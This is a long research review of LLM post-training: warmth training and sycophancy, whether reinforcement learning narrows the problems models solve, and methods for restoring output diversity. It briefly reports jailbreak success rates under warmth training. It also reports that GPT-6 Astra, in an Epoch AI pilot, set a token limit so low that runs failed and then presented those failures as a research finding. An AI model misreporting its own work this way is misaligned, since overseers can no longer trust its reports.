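Shi and colleagues also added emotional sentences to their test questions. The medical reasoning score of Llama without warmth training fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed users to crisis support instead of answering the question. The task-matched warm version fell only from 53% to 49%, so this warmth training didn't make the model lose more accuracy when users sounded upset. However, they didn't run the test on the warm models trained on ShareGPT, which are closer to those in the Oxford study.

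### Can a model be warm without giving in?

The effect of warmth training seems to depend on the content of the warm examples. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) made the users in conversations from the same ShareGPT collection blunt and disagreeable, while the assistant stayed warm and calmed things down. They then tested four small models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. Ordinary warmth training made jailbreaks succeed more often than before in two of the four models. Training on the new conversations made them succeed less often in all four, and the models' warmth scores still rose.

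This is promising for safety, but Cheung and Yang didn't test whether the models accepted false beliefs, and MMLU scores fell modestly in all four models. Their warmth measure is also doubtful. It uses GPT-2, an old language model, to estimate whether a text sounds more like a friend or a stranger. Shi and colleagues found that when the measure was used to choose the more empathetic of two similar answers, its choice matched people's only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Ibrahim and colleagues also used the measure, but they had human ratings as well.

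Research on steering suggests that some of these traits are easier to separate than others. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for praising a user, agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one, and steering along each direction changed that behaviour with little effect on the others. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), one direction made Gemma 3 more accurate but did little to stop it from abandoning correct answers when users objected. Another made it keep those answers more often but had little effect on accuracy.

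Warmth was harder to separate from sycophancy. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), steering a model away from sycophancy also made it less warm. The researchers adjusted the two steering directions so that they no longer overlapped, but steering towards warmth and away from sycophancy at the same time still reduced warmth.

Together, the Oxford study and the reply suggest that developers can separate manner from accuracy much more easily on structured tests than in conversation. Warm models kept most of their maths and multiple-choice scores when the training was light or resembled the tests, so a warm manner doesn't require a general loss of ability. But neither study produced a model that was clearly warmer and just as likely to correct a sad user's factual mistake. To find out how much of the drop in corrections comes from warmth, researchers would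 need to train original-tone, warm and cold versions of one large model on the same number of conversations, then compare their free-text answers.

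## Does reinforcement learning widen or narrow the problems a model can solve?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model much more likely to solve a problem on one attempt. But when both models get hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original model sometimes solves slightly more problems than the trained one. Some researchers conclude that RLVR only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. More recent tests suggest that the trained model can solve some new problems but can no longer solve some old ones, and that the total number it can solve often changes little.

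### The crossover

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and visual problems. The maths tests used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 8B. The models made 128 to 1,024 attempts at each problem in six benchmarks, which ranged from GSM8K to AIME, a difficult American school competition.

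The trained models solved more problems when given only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva maths benchmark, the largest base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and, during training, tested it on those problems and on 821 held-out ones.

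| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, held-out problems | pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the held-out problems, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than 1. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Most of the narrowing therefore came after pass@1 had nearly stopped rising. But when the team compared six training algorithms, three finished with a held-out pass@256 slightly above the base model's.

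Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR helps a model find solutions it could already produce but does not teach it new ones. On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-weight model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. Its base model solved those 19 and four others. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's written solutions, although the team checked this on only two problems. The trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when it was sampled at a higher temperature to make its output equally random.

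*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Without exploration from outside, RLVR mainly changes how often a model gives answers it already samples. If none of the model's attempts at a problem succeeds, RLVR has no correct answer to reinforce. Imitating a stronger model avoids this limit. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts.

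### Lucky guesses and unfinished answers

In maths, pass@k counts a problem as solved if the final answer is right, even when the reasoning is nonsense. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Base models may benefit more from lucky guesses because their answers vary more. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) found that GRPO cut the average number of different final answers per problem from 18 to about 4. Yang reports that Wen and colleagues (2026) attribute the crossover to the choice of measure and argue that RLVR improves the reasoning itself.

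Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case. The crossover also appeared in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests. Luck probably inflates the scores somewhat, but it is unlikely to be the main cause of the crossover.

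Limits on answer length can distort the comparison more. A model that runs out of space before it states an answer gets no credit. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small model trained with RLVR, against its base model on the same 1,000 problems. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut short 31% of the base model's answers and 12% of the trained model's. This hid the base model's advantage, and the curves didn't cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but the trained model's deficit after that point was within the margin of error. At 32,000 tokens, where few answers hit the limit, the crossover was statistically clear.

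In programming, a very tight limit of 2,000 tokens had the opposite effect. DeepScaleR and another trained model ran out of space more often than their base model, and both scored below it at every number of attempts up to 64. A pass@k comparison therefore means little unless the reader also knows the length limit.

Two curves can also cross on a chart by chance. The scores for 100 and 101 attempts, for example, come from the same generated answers, so they rise and fall together, and separate error bars can't establish that the curves cross. Yang's test requires clear evidence of both a lead at few attempts and a deficit at many. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, one narrowly passed, and none passed after a correction for multiple tests.

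The crossovers may still be real. The nine models included four that Yue and colleagues had used, and all four fell behind their base models after 25 to 74 attempts. The test can easily miss a small loss. For one of the other models, Yang estimated that the test had only a 21% chance of detecting the loss suggested by the data.

### Problems gained and problems lost

In ProRL, the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues, Liu and colleagues argued in 2025 that longer training on more varied tasks lets a model solve problems its base model can't, and keeps it ahead no matter how many attempts both get.

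Yang retested the ProRL model and three others on 1,060 competition problems, after removing any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data. Each model had 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | Base model's pass@1 | Trained model's pass@1 | Change in pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 60% | 68% | −2.0 points |
| ProRL-1.5B | 60% | 72% | −2.1 points |
| AceReason-7B | 74% | 80% | +0.8 points |
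| Skywork-OR1-7B | 74% | 78% | −0.1 points |

The two small models clearly lost coverage, while the two larger ones showed no clear loss. Size may not explain the difference, since the models were also trained differently. ProRL gained more reliability than DeepScaleR for about the same loss of coverage, which gives some support to longer and more varied training. The problems were all maths, so ProRL may still have widened the model's coverage in other subjects.

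ProRL never solved 33 problems that its base model had solved. The net loss implies that it solved about 11 that the base model had missed. If training had changed nothing, these two numbers would differ only by chance. So Liu and colleagues were right that the model could solve problems its base model had missed, but on this test it lost about three times as many as it gained.

Two AIME problems show that reliability can rise while coverage falls. The base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one problem in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. The average success rate rose from 11% to 41%, while the number of problems solved at least once fell from two to one.

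On the problems they lost, the trained models nearly always finished within the length limit. For a typical lost problem, more than half of their answers were the same wrong one. Yang also gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to each of nine problems it had lost in an earlier test. Even with the first 4,096 tokens supplied, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

Small drops in success rate on hard problems matter a lot when a model gets many attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers its success rate to 0.01%, that chance falls to 2.5%. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves a general version of this. As the number of attempts grows, the base model must eventually overtake the trained one if training lowers success rates on a large group of problems that the base model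 solves only very rarely; otherwise it might not. On this account, Yue and colleagues and the ProRL team could both be right about their own models.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute diversity collapse to training on problems the model can already solve. RLVR typically samples eight answers per problem. If one is correct, the estimated success rate (pass@1) is 1/8, and the estimated chance of success within 256 attempts (pass@256) is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can hardly raise pass@256, and it may still make the model's answers less varied.

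Their results fit this explanation. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had missed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others. Some of the apparent gains in solvable problems may be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average will miss it in all 256 attempts about 60% of the time.

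The stronger evidence comes from an experiment that changed the training. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight of the model's answers were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. The model had no successes to copy, so training could only make its wrong answers less likely and other answers more likely. A refined version of this method matched or exceeded the base model's pass@256 on all four benchmarks. On OlympiadBench it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for ordinary GRPO, and kept pass@256 at 78.5%. This favours the shared-pressure explanation for coverage, because a different choice of problems and weights kept most of the gain in reliability without the loss of coverage.

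### Imitation and averaged weights

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues trained two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, for ten passes over a set of worked maths solutions. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

They explain the difference by how failures are distributed. If e is a model's chance of failing a problem on one attempt, then over a whole benchmark

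pass@2 = 1 − (average e)² − variance of e.

Pass@2 rises when the average failure rate falls, and also when failure rates become more equal across problems. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem has the same pass@1 as one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, but the first model does better with repeated attempts. Long fine-tuning lowered the average failure rate but increased the variance across problems, because the model became nearly certain to solve some and nearly certain to fail on others.

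To fix this, they averaged each weight in the fine-tuned model with the same weight in a copy saved after the first pass. The averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the fine-tuned model and a higher pass@k than the early copy. Raising the temperature, by contrast, increased variety but lowered accuracy on single attempts. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged model.

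This is good evidence against a strict trade-off, because the final model could improve on both measures without any new examples. But most experiments used very small models. When the team fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights on a broader set of reasoning problems, its pass@k never fell, although it rose more slowly later in training.

Yang found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) increased the number of problems a model could solve. Yang trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,405 reference solutions and four others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then tested them on 3,000 new problems, allowing up to 4,096 attempts on the hard ones. The SFT model solved 24 more problems than the base model. The GRPO models fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer problems, a loss of about half a percent at most.

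The two findings about SFT are compatible because they use different baselines. Yang compared a model after three passes with its base model, while Dang and colleagues compared late stages of fine-tuning with earlier ones. Training on new solutions may widen coverage at first, but repeating them for too long may then narrow it.

### The same problems, solved more dependably

Reliability can change a lot while coverage stays nearly the same, as it did in Olmo 3. Karouzos and colleagues found that nearly all versions of the model solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K problems within sixteen attempts, but their single-attempt accuracy ranged from about 50% to 93%. For school maths, post-training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

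Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, can recover some of that reliability without training. Over sixteen attempts, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, from 56% to about 80%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 points. The base model's mistakes were scattered, and the right answer was often more common than any one wrong answer, so voting removed many of them. Think usually gave the same answer every time, so voting rarely changed the result. It also had little room to improve, since it was already right 93% of the time.

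Voting selects the most common answer, whereas pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct. On TruthfulQA, voting made every model worse, because the models often converged on the popular misconception that the question was testing. A model can therefore be able to produce the right answer and still give users the wrong one, even after voting over sixteen attempts.

A crossover can also occur between two post-trained models. With one attempt per problem on HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of the problems and Instruct solved 81.2%. Within sixteen attempts, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%, a difference of about four problems out of 164.

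### Discoveries by trained models

In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that smooth fluid motion under the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time, solving one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) provides a written proof and a version in Lean. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on the problem, exchanging 2.7 million messages and generating roughly 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent.

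Agents that can divide up work and follow instructions have presumably had extensive post-training. Even if that training narrowed the range of problems they can solve, such agents have still found a proof that people had sought for decades, which counts against any claim that trained models can only repeat known results.

The proof doesn't show whether RLVR widened the model's coverage, because there is no comparison with the base model given the same time and tools. The agents also shared their work, so they were not 10,000 independent attempts, and pass@k assumes independence. Coverage is the share of problems a model can solve, so measuring it requires counting failures as well as this one success. Human work also influenced the choice of problem. IBTimes Australia reports that OpenAI began after hearing rumours that two mathematicians had solved a related problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI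 Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the result is controversial.

Greater reliability can extend coverage on long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 100 consecutive steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It would complete the proof about once in five billion attempts. At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. The difference would be smaller for real agents, which can go back and correct mistakes. Still, after RLVR a model could fail at a few short competition problems it used to solve, yet solve long ones it previously had almost no chance of solving.

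The leading models look less impressive in Epoch AI's tests of its own everyday work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that the organisation sets for its employees. They did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

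In the next round, Hong found that none of six models met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

These results don't show how wide the models' coverage is, because the tests measure the quality of finished work and don't include base models. A model that writes an unworkable research plan might produce a better one on its twentieth attempt. To measure coverage, Epoch AI would have to collect many plans from each model and count the tasks for which at least one was good enough. Wide coverage would help only if the model or a person could recognise the best plan, which is harder than having a computer check a proof.

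## Can range be raised without losing reliability?

Several methods make a model's answers more varied with little measured loss of quality. Some change only the prompt, some combine a post-trained model with its base model, and others retrain the model. Most recover only part of the variety that post-training removed, and few of the experiments check whether the model gets worse at maths or programming.

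A method that increases variety is evidence against a fixed trade-off only if its quality is higher than any temperature setting gives at the same level of variety. Suppose a developer tries many temperature settings and finds that one gives stories with a spread of 20 and a quality of 60, while another gives a spread of 30 and a quality of 50. These settings lie on a trade-off curve. A new method that reaches a spread of 30 with a quality of 50 only moves the model along this curve, but one that reaches a spread of 30 with a quality of 58 shifts the curve, because no temperature setting could match it.

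### Why a higher temperature does so little

A model gives each possible next token a probability p. At temperature T, the sampling program raises every p to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures above 1 therefore make unlikely tokens more common.

Suppose a model sets 99% of its bedtime stories in a lighthouse and 1% in a bakery. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the bakery's share to about 4.5%. But the higher temperature also applies to every later word. If one suitable word has a probability of 99% and 1,000 unsuitable words share the other 1%, the chance of an unsuitable word rises to about 32%. The sentences become incoherent long before the locations become varied. Discarding very unlikely words limits the damage, but it may also discard the bakery.

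In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) tried temperatures from 0 to 2 on translation and summarisation, using versions of Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about 7 billion weights. Variety generally rose with temperature, while quality stayed fairly stable up to 1.0 and then dropped sharply.

The timing of added randomness also matters. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, reports that base models begin an answer with many likely continuations, while post-training concentrates the probability on a few from the start. The choices narrow further as the text grows, so adding randomness halfway through a story changes little besides the wording. The dissertation proposes starting at a high temperature and lowering it as the answer proceeds, and reports that this improves RLVR training.

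*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to what the model has learned, not to how a program samples from it. It describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for, say, five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. A model that favours typical responses will answer "tell me a joke" with one familiar joke, but when asked for a distribution, it will typically give a range of jokes. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, the probabilities averaged over ten trials were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of pre-training text. Models asked to name one state at a time repeatedly named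 a few, such as California and Texas.

The team tested ten models on poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts per task and 30 responses per prompt. Spread rose to 1.6 to 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. Each cell in the story results below gives the spread and then an AI judge's quality score, both as percentages.

| Model | One story per request | List of five | Five with probabilities | Five with probabilities, then five more |
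|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 17 / 50 | 25 / 45 | 28 / 43 | 28 / 45 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 / 44 | 29 / 38 | 35 / 38 | 37 / 41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19 / 60 | 28 / 55 | 29 / 55 | 31 / 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 / 66 | 30 / 66 | 35 / 66 | 37 / 68 |
| o3 | 26 / 71 | 30 / 72 | 36 / 72 | 39 / 73 |

GPT-4.1 mini and Llama produced more varied stories, but their quality fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 gained variety with no loss of quality, and GPT-4.1 lost very little when it produced its stories over several turns. Verbalized sampling therefore seems to improve the trade-off between variety and quality mainly for stronger models, which may be better at writing five stories at once. In a separate test on poems, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved a better balance with verbalized sampling than with ordinary prompts across temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4.

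Much of the benefit comes from asking for a list, even without probabilities. Human raters scored how different two jokes were on a four-point scale, and the averages were 1.83 for separate requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. Stories were an exception, because a list alone barely raised the average, from 2.74 to 2.76, while a list with probabilities raised it to 3.06.

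*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. On questions with many right answers, GPT-4o named 93% of them within 100 attempts when asked plainly for all of them, and 78% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Most of that gap came from differences between the prompts other than the request for probabilities. Adding that request to an otherwise similar prompt changed the result by between 1 and 6 points, in either direction.

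Range can be raised on simple facts with little loss of correctness. *Verbalized Sampling* collected 100 responses to each of 40 questions such as "Name a US state". GPT-4.1 found 9% of the valid answers when it gave one answer at a time, 61% when it gave lists of twenty, and 66% when the lists included probabilities. The share of correct responses fell from 100% to 97%. The paper also reports no loss of safety or of accuracy on commonsense questions.

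The spread figures can be high, though, even when a model keeps repeating the same few answers. Suppose a model receives six requests for five jokes and returns the same five unrelated jokes every time. Of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 jokes, 360 contain two different jokes, so the average distance is 0.83, close to the maximum, although there are only five distinct jokes. Someone who reads the whole list gets variety, but a teacher whose thirty pupils all ask for story ideas might see the same five ideas thirty times.

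More variety in one model's output can make another model more reliable. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions, a third model solved them, and three small models were fine-tuned on the solutions. Before fine-tuning, the small models averaged 32.8% on three maths benchmarks. Training on questions written one at a time lowered the average to 30.6%, while training on questions from the versions of verbalized sampling raised it to between 36.1% and 37.5%.

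### Telling a model to be creative

A simpler prompt can also raise range. Beaty and colleagues gave 18 leading models five tasks, including inventing uses for objects, solving design problems and writing short stories. Each model did every task under two instructions, "be creative" and "be effective". The creative instruction raised novelty and diversity scores by 1.40 standard deviations after adjusting for length. The standard deviation here measures how much the change varied between models, so 1.40 means that nearly all of them moved in the same direction. In a separate test of ten models, turning on reasoning shifted scores by only 0.34.

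Three AI judges accepted 99.4% of the 2,700 responses as valid. This is limited evidence about quality, because the judges screened out off-task or unresponsive answers and didn't assess whether a design would work as well as the "effective" one. The comparison also lacks a neutral prompt, so some of the gap could come from "be effective" making models more conventional than usual.

The novelty score is higher when a response connects distant ideas, so it could rise even if a model gave everyone the same unusual answer. The instruction clearly changes what models write, but the experiment can't show whether it changes the tradeoff between range and reliability.

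Another option is to change the language a model thinks in. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that mixing several languages across samples raised the upper limit on variety and broadened the range of cultural knowledge and values in the outputs.

### Can prompting repair what training removed?

Karouzos and colleagues argue that nothing done at inference, when the finished model writes its answers, can restore the spread Olmo 3 lost. *Verbalized Sampling* suggests otherwise, based on tests of the 70-billion-weight version of Tulu 3 on poems. Under ordinary prompting, spread fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the post-trained versions stayed at around 30%.

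The two findings are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the model's written reasoning but kept asking for one answer at a time. Verbalized sampling changes the request, and a model can give a narrow range of answers to one request and a broad range to another with the same weights. Dierking and colleagues had already shown, using value dilemmas, that a model's default answers can narrow before it loses the ability to answer differently.

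*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) suggests why changing the request might help. A model may be able to describe a distribution in which ten digits are equally likely and still pick 3 nearly every time. The paper tests a range of corrective prompts, including one that lists how often the model has picked each digit and instructs it to do better. If describing is easier than sampling, the model can list the options and an ordinary program can choose among them.

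In *Verbalized Sampling*, models simulated conversations about giving to charity. At each turn the model proposed several replies, and a program picked one at random. This made the simulated donations more like those of real people. Averaged over nine models, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations fell from 0.39 to 0.20.

With prompting, Tulu 3 regained only a little over half of the spread it had lost. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) found that asking three smaller models, including one from the Olmo 3 family, directly for varied answers fell well short of retraining them. So the claim that the loss can't be repaired at inference is too strong in general, but it holds for the default answers and probably for part of the loss in small models. Running verbalized sampling on every stage of Olmo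 3 and counting only the good answers would give a more exact figure.

### Combining a model with its earlier self

Developers who have both the base model and the post-trained one can combine them. One way is to average the model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint, which helped small models in maths. Sumita and colleagues instead combine layers, the successive steps in which a model processes each token. They take the first i layers from the post-trained model and the rest from the base model. This requires no training, and developers can adjust the mixture by changing i.

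They built every possible mixture of the two 7-billion-weight pairs, 31 for Llama 2 and 27 for Qwen 2.5, and collected ten outputs for each of 500 inputs per task. The outputs of nearly all the mixtures had more spread in meaning than the post-trained model's. As i increased, the spread generally moved from the base model's level towards the post-trained model's.

To compare the dial with temperature, the team measured the area of the combinations of spread and quality that at least one setting could match or beat. A larger area means a better trade-off between them. For Llama 2 on translation, the mixtures' area was 2.3 times that of the post-trained model run at different temperatures. On summarisation, it was 3.1 times as large. For Qwen 2.5, the mixtures beat the post-trained model but did no better than the base model with its temperature adjusted.

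The comparison unfairly disadvantages post-trained models because Sumita and colleagues gave every model plain text, without the chat format that assistants are trained to use. Qwen's post-trained version did worse than its base model on translation and summarisation, the only tasks for which they measured quality. Users rarely want ten different answers to those tasks. On stories, some Qwen mixtures had even more spread than the base model, but without quality scores we can't tell whether the stories were inventive or incoherent. Sumita and colleagues warn that the mixtures may lose some of the post-trained model's safety behaviour.

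Yang's dissertation describes BACO (base-aligned collaboration), a method that runs the base model and the aligned model side by side without changing either. A rule called a router determines which model supplies each token, and moving the router's threshold changes the balance between variety and quality. Yang reports that BACO reaches combinations of variety and quality that a single model can't reach by adjusting settings such as temperature, and that tests with checkable answers support this. BACO tends to end answers too early, and it requires access to the base model, which companies seldom release for their leading products.

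### Retraining for answers that differ

Samuel and colleagues' method, ReDiPO, uses the base model as a source of ideas and the post-trained model as an editor. They started with 5,535 prompts for brainstorming, creative writing and open questions, and proceeded as follows:

1. Each model writes 16 answers to a prompt, and the post-trained model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style while keeping the topic.
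2. An AI judge removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes those that follow the prompt much less well than the post-trained model usually does.
3. Each remaining answer receives a score of one minus its similarity to the closest other answer. A near-copy of any other answer therefore scores close to 0.
4. The team pairs answers with similar rewards, labels the more distinctive one as preferred, and keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest differences.
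5. The post-trained model learns from these pairs by ordinary DPO.

Ordinary preference data train a model to prefer the better answer. Pairing answers of similar quality is the important step here, because it trains the model to prefer the less common one.

The main test was NoveltyBench, which counts how many meaningfully different answers a model gives to the same prompt. The table also includes DivPO, an earlier method that favors unusual answers among those with high rewards. The last column is calculated from the other columns.

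| Model | Base | Post-trained | After DivPO | After ReDiPO | Share of the loss recovered by ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 | 55% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 | 62% |

ReDiPO raised the post-trained models' scores by 134%, 33% and 44%. Olmo 3 scored only 5.76 when the team chose the pairs at random, so very little of the gain comes from the extra training alone.

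DivPO may have failed here because this version judged how unusual an answer was by the probability of its words, which can reward odd phrasing as easily as a new idea. Samuel and colleagues point out that choosing among a model's existing answers also can't bring back ideas the model no longer produces. However, they are a rival team and implemented DivPO themselves, so their results may understate how well it works.

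Most losses in reliability were small. Scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, stayed within 0.7 points, and all three models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests. Qwen lost 0.41 points on a ten-point conversation test. Llama's accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 74% to 68%, but ordinary DPO, which doesn't reward variety, lowered it to 65%, so rewarding variety probably didn't cause the drop. Each result comes from a single training run. The conversation test includes a few maths and coding questions, but the main evaluation has no dedicated benchmark for either.

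DDPO, which gives more weight to training pairs whose preferred answer is unusual, produced more range than ReDiPO but much less reliability. When used to train Qwen3-4B on prompts from DDPO's own creative-writing data, it scored 6.83 on NoveltyBench, compared with 5.88 for ReDiPO. But the DDPO model followed only 57% of precise instructions, compared with ReDiPO's 82%, and complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with ReDiPO's 7.5%. DDPO was designed for creative writing, where those losses may matter less.

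Reinforcement learning can also take variety into account, as GX-Chen and colleagues do by adjusting the rewards. *PRISM* (2026) instead changes the model that reinforcement learning starts from. It first trains the model with a control that steers it between several kinds of correct answer, so that its attempts during reinforcement learning are more varied. In maths and code, this preserved variety that models lost when they started from standard SFT. Variety is directly useful during training because a model that keeps trying the same solution gives reinforcement learning nothing new to reward.

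### Do methods that reduce hallucination reduce creativity?

If one dial controlled both accuracy and imagination, every method for reducing made-up facts would also make a model less creative. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, expected roughly that, and tested three methods:

- Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, write questions that check the draft, answer them and then revise.
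- DoLa compares the next-word predictions of a late layer with those of an earlier one, and favours words whose probability grew between the two.
- Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt.

The models had between 1 and 70 billion weights. In one benchmark, they solved programming problems under a growing list of constraints, such as a ban on a particular technique. A solution counted as more divergent if it used techniques absent from about 30 human solutions to the same problem. In the other benchmark, three of the models revised stories to meet up to 39 constraints. The diversity score measured how rarely a story repeated its phrases.

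Chain of Verification raised divergent scores in most models, by up to about 12.5% for the smallest model on code and by about 2% to 8% on stories. DoLa lowered them slightly on code and by about 2% to 8% on stories. Retrieval had no consistent effect, perhaps because the retrieved documents were rarely relevant. All three methods barely changed the models' ability to produce correct work within the constraints.

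Banerjee and colleagues then looked for the layers whose activity best predicted a divergent answer, and found them mostly near the input. DoLa subtracts the predictions of earlier layers, which may be why it reduces variety. Strengthening the five most predictive layers and weakening the five least predictive raised divergent scores in Llama and Qwen models without harming correctness. A version tuned on Llama's answers failed on Qwen's, so the layers to adjust differ between models.

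These results are evidence against a single trade-off between accuracy and creativity, although most of the effects are only a few per cent. The study measured creativity but not how many factual errors each method removed from the same models. The code score also counts unusual techniques in programs that don't work, and the story score measures wording within one story. A stronger test would measure factual errors, correctness and variation in meaning for the same set of answers.

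### Which methods shift the curve?

Whether range can be raised without losing reliability depends on the model as well as the method. A method can also look better than it is if it is compared with one that is badly set up.

| Method | Effect on the curve | Models tested | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Mostly moves along it | 7 billion weights, and large commercial models | Little testing of temperatures that change during an answer |
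| Verbalized sampling | Shifts it for strong models, closer to moving along it for weaker ones | Small to leading models of 2025 | Whether different users receive the same list |
| "Be creative" | Unclear | 18 leading models | Quality compared with a neutral prompt |
| Stacking layers | Shifts it for Llama 2, doubtful for Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion weights | Quality of stories, and a fair test in chat format |
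| ReDiPO | Probably shifts it | 4 to 8 billion weights | Accuracy in maths and programming |
| DDPO | Moves along it, at a high price | 4 billion weights | Results on larger models |
| Chain of Verification | May shift it slightly | 1 to 70 billion weights | Factual accuracy in the same experiment |

The training methods have the strongest evidence for changing a model's default answers, but only in small models. The prompting methods work on large models, but the user has to know to ask for several answers. A company could partly solve this by adding the request automatically and showing the user one of the answers at random, though the model would then generate text that nobody reads.

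### Different plots with the same shape

A model's stories can also become more varied on the usual measures while staying alike in ways those measures miss. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examined the emotional arc of stories (how the mood rises and falls) and their type of opening. Both remained uniform even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity. The paper tentatively attributes this to an unstated bias in preference data toward certain arcs and openings, which training amplifies.

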